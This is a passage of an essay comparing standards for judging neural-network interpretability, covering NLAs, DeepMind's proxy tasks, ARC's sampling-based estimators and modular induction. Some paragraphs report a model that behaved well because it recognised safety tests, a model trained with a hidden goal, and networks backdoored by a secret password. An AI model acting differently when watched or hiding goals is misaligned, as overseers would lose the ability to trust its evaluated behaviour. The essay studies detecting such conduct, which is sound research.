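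*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested individual claims in another NLA for a Qwen model by reversing them and checking whether the reconstruction changed. Only about 2% of the prominent specific claims showed clear signs of affecting the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to check any single claim reliably.

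The adding network doesn't use English, but we can imagine the same test for it. The highest-scoring description of its activations for 60 + 70 would be "60, 70". A reader with a copy of the network could rebuild every activation perfectly from those two numbers, but would learn nothing about circles. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions the corresponding risk for NLAs, which could score well by repeating the text that produced the activations.

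They also tested whether better reconstruction makes NLAs more useful for finding out what a model knows. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. All the measures they tracked improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model solved mathematical problems.

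In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. They kept the gain in prediction and slowed the growth in unsupported details by using descriptions to distinguish whole distributions of activations instead of to reconstruct a single activation.

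Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding truth directly, with an AI judge that gave the NLA credit for claims the text supports and penalised false ones. Over a short final stage of training, this made the checkable claims much more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made false claims easy to avoid. The judge could also check only claims about the text, whereas people use NLAs mainly to learn about a model's thinking that doesn't appear in its output.

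## Is prediction an adequate standard for interpretability?

Copies, lookup tables and false descriptions can all score well on prediction tests, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Some now judge their work by whether it solves practical problems, and others by the kind of explanation it gives. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, keeps prediction as the standard but limits the computing time. A few people would rather change the predictor so that it produces only models people can read.

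### Judging the work by its uses

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. It then picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

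Its main example comes from Anthropic's usual safety tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

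The team drew a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error without knowing what a lower error meant. It learned more from a practical test. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few readable components would work better on unfamiliar data, and the results mostly contradicted this. It still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

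Google DeepMind warns that people can also over-optimize for a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" may score perfectly on a benchmark but miss the lies that matter.

The blogger yogesh sees a deeper problem, described in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). If methods are judged on practical tasks, those that survive will be the ones that beat simple baselines, whether or not they help anyone understand anything. Looking inside a network takes extra work, but the result has to compete with easier methods such as rewriting the prompt. Suppose a readable classifier catches 93% of harmful requests and an unreadable one catches 95%. A team that goes by the score will drop the readable one, even if they were learning from it how the network recognises harm.

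The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model only through its ordinary interface, failed. This is a good test of whether people can discover something important about a model. But the successful teams could also search the training data, and someone who finds the goal that way may learn nothing about how the network represents it.

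Google DeepMind also allows a proxy task to be any prediction that follows from a hypothesis about the network and could turn out false. So whenever the aim is understanding, the practical standard again becomes a test of prediction.

Some critics add that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. The mathematicians who developed matrices, which were later used in atomic physics, would have failed any proxy task about atoms. Others ask what the practical programme could achieve even if it succeeded. A comment, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, points out that full understanding might give guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. The team would reply that such guarantees still seem far out of reach, and that it wants results within about ten years. That is a reasonable way to choose projects,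 but it doesn't provide a standard for judging when someone has understood a network.

### Matching the network step by step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to say what such understanding would be. They define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for the algorithms inside networks, by four conditions on its explanations:

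- *Model-level.* The explanation is about the network itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
- *Ontic.* It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* It follows the causes from input to output without leaving gaps.
- *Falsifiable.* Evidence could show that it is wrong.

They think a network that does well on unfamiliar data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps by which it computes its answers. They call a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. An explanation that matches only the outputs has "behavioural" faithfulness. The rule for addition alone is faithful only in this way to the network that adds on a circle.

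A copy of the network matches every step perfectly, so faithfulness can't be the whole standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations that compress and that people can understand. They accept that the best explanation therefore depends on who wants it and why. A safety guarantee, for example, needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer a model. It also isn't easy to check that an explanation describes the real steps, as the 45,500 rival explanations of the tiny XOR network showed.

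The programme also depends on people being able to understand what they find, a conjecture Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable class. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class or argue that either form is true.

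The conjecture would be false if a network depended on an "alien concept", one that no human could grasp however good the explanation. Such a concept would be hard to recognise, because people who fail to understand a network may not have found the right idea yet. For some time, researchers couldn't see how certain networks multiply, until someone put the numbers in a different order. Even if people never succeed, a defender can say that the network had only memorised answers or learned a collection of faulty shortcuts, which the conjecture doesn't cover.

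Teaching provides better evidence. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, so people can learn some concepts that began in a machine. But the researchers first discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another program, so the experiment couldn't have found an alien one.

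To make the conjecture testable, someone would have to set numerical limits beforehand. For example, the claim could be that for any network that passes a certain test on unfamiliar data, a trained person can learn, within a year, an explanation that accounts for 90% of the network's behaviour. A long run of failures to learn such explanations would then count against the conjecture. Without such limits, I think Explanatory Optimism is a reasonable working hope, but not yet a scientific claim.

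### Doing better than sampling

ARC wants to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic, and its proposal doesn't depend on human understanding. Running the network on random inputs and counting the catastrophes won't work if they are very rare.

Knowing the network's structure could help in estimating the probability of rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10^(−18), so sampling would need about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

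The proposed standard generalises this idea. Suppose we want to know a network's average output over all its inputs.

1. We choose an accuracy. The average of N random runs is typically off by the spread of the outputs (their standard deviation) divided by √N, so 10,000 runs give an error of about 1% of the spread.
2. Someone supplies an explanation of the network, written in a formal language and not much longer than the list of the network's parameters.
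3. An algorithm, the estimator, reads the network and the explanation, and has about as much computing time as those 10,000 runs would take.
4. Its typical error must be no larger than that of sampling.
5. It must be "mechanistic", which means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The time limit prevents us from using a copy to compute the exact average. If the input has 100 bits, we would have to run the copy on all of the roughly 10^30 possible inputs. With time for 10,000 runs, the best we can do with a copy is to estimate the average by sampling. The standard is to be more accurate than that estimate.

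Someone could also cheat by writing the average into the explanation. ARC prevents this by having the estimator answer a randomly chosen question, such as what the average output is when the first 50 bits have particular values. There are 2^50 such questions, so a short explanation can't list all the answers.

The last condition is the strangest. Suppose there is no reason to expect a network's average output to differ from 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, and Solomonoff induction would also give a high probability to another 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked, so its overall estimate stays very close to 0 until it has an explanation of why the others should also give 1. The reason for this condition is that ARC's researchers worry that training may produce a network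 that behaves well only on the inputs people check.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), an earlier ARC paper, applies the same idea to a network's performance. An estimator given no explanation of a trained network should treat the network's weights as random and expect it to do badly. A good explanation lowers the estimated loss towards the real one.

So far the clearest successes are with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random weights. Suppose a single neuron outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the input follows a standard bell curve. A formula gives the average output directly, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For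 whole networks, the researchers use the weights to work out how the activations in each layer are distributed. They track the averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and sometimes similar quantities for groups of three or four.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of this method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked groups of four. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples would take, it could estimate probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling would nearly always have found no cases.

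These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current programs spend most of their running time on other steps. ARC has since started a public contest to improve the method.

The same paper shows why the "mechanistic" condition matters. Wu and colleagues also tried spreading inputs more evenly than random ones, which was up to ten times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Spacing out the inputs doesn't explain a network, so doing better than sampling isn't enough to show understanding. The standard therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC admits it can't define precisely.

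Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What researchers have explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | Everything, with an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less everything, with an estimate about as good as sampling |
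| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Five of the 16 neurons, with no adequate estimate |

The smallest network compares two weighted numbers, and the weights depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the weights can't cause a mistake. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network is wrong only when the two numbers are nearly the same. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

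They also count the bits of "surprise" in the explanation, which total about 40. For instance, checking whether a parameter is positive counts as one bit, and checking that two weights agree to one part in 2,000 counts as about 11. ARC says we fully understand a network when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into it, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. Going through the regions one by one wouldn't work for the largest network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list.

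In the network with 432 parameters, the researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't explain most of the trained network's neurons or calculate its accuracy. Readers have since described more of the neurons, partly by fitting formulas to recorded activations. To meet the standard, they would have to deduce those patterns from the weights.

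ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, while language models have billions of parameters. ARC hopes to build up explanations while a network is training. In a later post giving a personal view, one of its researchers acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

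Success would still not help someone in Green's position, because ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and as hard to read.

### Searching only for readable models

Another option is to build readability into the predictor. Solomonoff induction would find programs that predict the world, but they might be even harder to read than the weights of a neural network. A proposal called modular induction would search only for models made of separate parts that match human concepts. With such a model, someone could find the part that represents diamonds, for example, and use it to give a machine a goal.

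The first version of the idea uses the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that change by simple rules, and considers only patterns that stay still. The goal is to find the shortest file that reproduces the grid, but the file must store each repeated pattern once and then refer to it by position. Larger patterns can contain smaller ones. This should pick out common shapes, but it can't classify two patterns as the same kind of thing unless they match cell for cell. That is a limitation because real objects of the same kind, such as two oak trees, don't match atom for atom.

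The second version therefore allows variation. It stores a prototype of each concept and, for each example, the bits needed to turn the prototype into that example. Suppose a scene contains ten trees. The prototype takes 300 bits, and each tree takes 60 bits for its differences from the prototype and 10 for its position, for a total of 1,000 bits. But a single program that draws the whole scene might take only 900, because it can share work between the trees in ways that separate parts can't. The search would then store the entire scene as one "prototype" with one example, with no separate concept of a tree.

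This problem is general because, apart from a small constant, the shortest program for a whole is never longer than the shortest programs for its parts put together. The proposal's author tried several ways to make the search prefer separate parts, found that none worked, and moved on to a hierarchy without prototypes. All of this is theoretical and assumes a world in which the observer sees everything and nothing moves.

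Some people think the restriction is unnecessary because an efficient program reuses its own functions, so a very short model of the world would already have parts that we could look for afterwards. That may be true, but the parts that save the most bits needn't match human concepts. For example, the 900-bit program also reuses its functions, but it needn't have one that draws a tree.

A restricted search also loses the guarantee of Solomonoff's theorem. If the search covers only readable models and none of them describes the world accurately, the predictions may never become accurate. Something similar may be true of neural networks. Google DeepMind sees some progress on networks that are readable by design, but no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace the leading models.

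### Predicting an agent without running it

All these standards might be impossible to meet. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result much faster than by going through its steps. Rule 30, the cellular automaton that the language models failed to predict, seems to be irreducible. Computer scientists have also proved that some tasks have no method much faster than the best known one. If a complex agent is irreducible, the argument goes, we can predict what it will do only by running it, so no explanation could predict better than a copy.

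The usual reply is that we rarely need to predict everything. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but we can predict its pressure. Physics may be unusually suited to this kind of prediction, since the small details of a gas mostly average out. But in 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that we can sometimes predict even an irreducible cellular automaton by grouping its cells into blocks and ignoring some of the detail.

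The same can be true of agents. You can't predict every move of a much better chess player, or you could play as well as they do, but you can predict that they will probably win. Under the standard rating system, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% of the points. Ratings are calculated from past results, so this prediction requires no understanding of how either player plays. Wu and colleagues conjecture that we could also estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategy. They call the conjecture bold, and nobody has come close to making such an estimate.

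ARC's standard allows for some irreducibility. Suppose a network's output depends on only ten of its input bits, with no pattern to how it depends on them. Given an explanation that identifies those bits, the estimator can run the network on as many of their 1,024 combinations as time allows. It will do at least as well as sampling, although part of the network's behaviour remains unexplained.

Coarse predictions are much less useful when a single detail matters. For example, a network might behave well unless the input contains a secret 128-bit password. The prediction that it always behaves well would almost never fail on random inputs, but anyone who knew the password could make it fail. ARC therefore wants to search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe while training the network to behave safely on them.

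Even that may fail if someone has deliberately scrambled the network. Most cryptographers believe that a kind of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody could tell in a reasonable time which of them a scrambled version came from. For example, nobody could tell whether a scrambled program that prints 010101 began as a switch or a counter. This is why ARC wants to watch a network during training, before its structure becomes too hard to find.

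I think the argument from irreducibility shows that a short explanation can't predict everything an agent does. It is a much weaker objection to finding out how often the agent fails, or which parts cause a certain kind of failure.

### What each standard would accept

Four examples show where the standards disagree:

| Example | Useful on a task | Explains each step | Beats sampling | Readable model |
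|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the network | No, it adds nothing | No, though it matches every step | No, it only ties | No |
| The pattern that stopped Claude from recognising tests | Yes | No | No, it estimates nothing | No |
| The circle algorithm for addition | Only if a task needs it | Yes | Only if someone uses it to estimate accuracy | Yes |
| An unreadable explanation that gives good estimates of rare failures | Yes | Not to a person | Yes, if the estimates are mechanistic | No |

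Of these examples, only the circle algorithm would satisfy someone who wants to know how a network works. Its practical value depends on the task, and Nanda and colleagues used it to track the network's training. The unreadable explanation might do far more to prevent a disaster, without helping anyone understand the network better.
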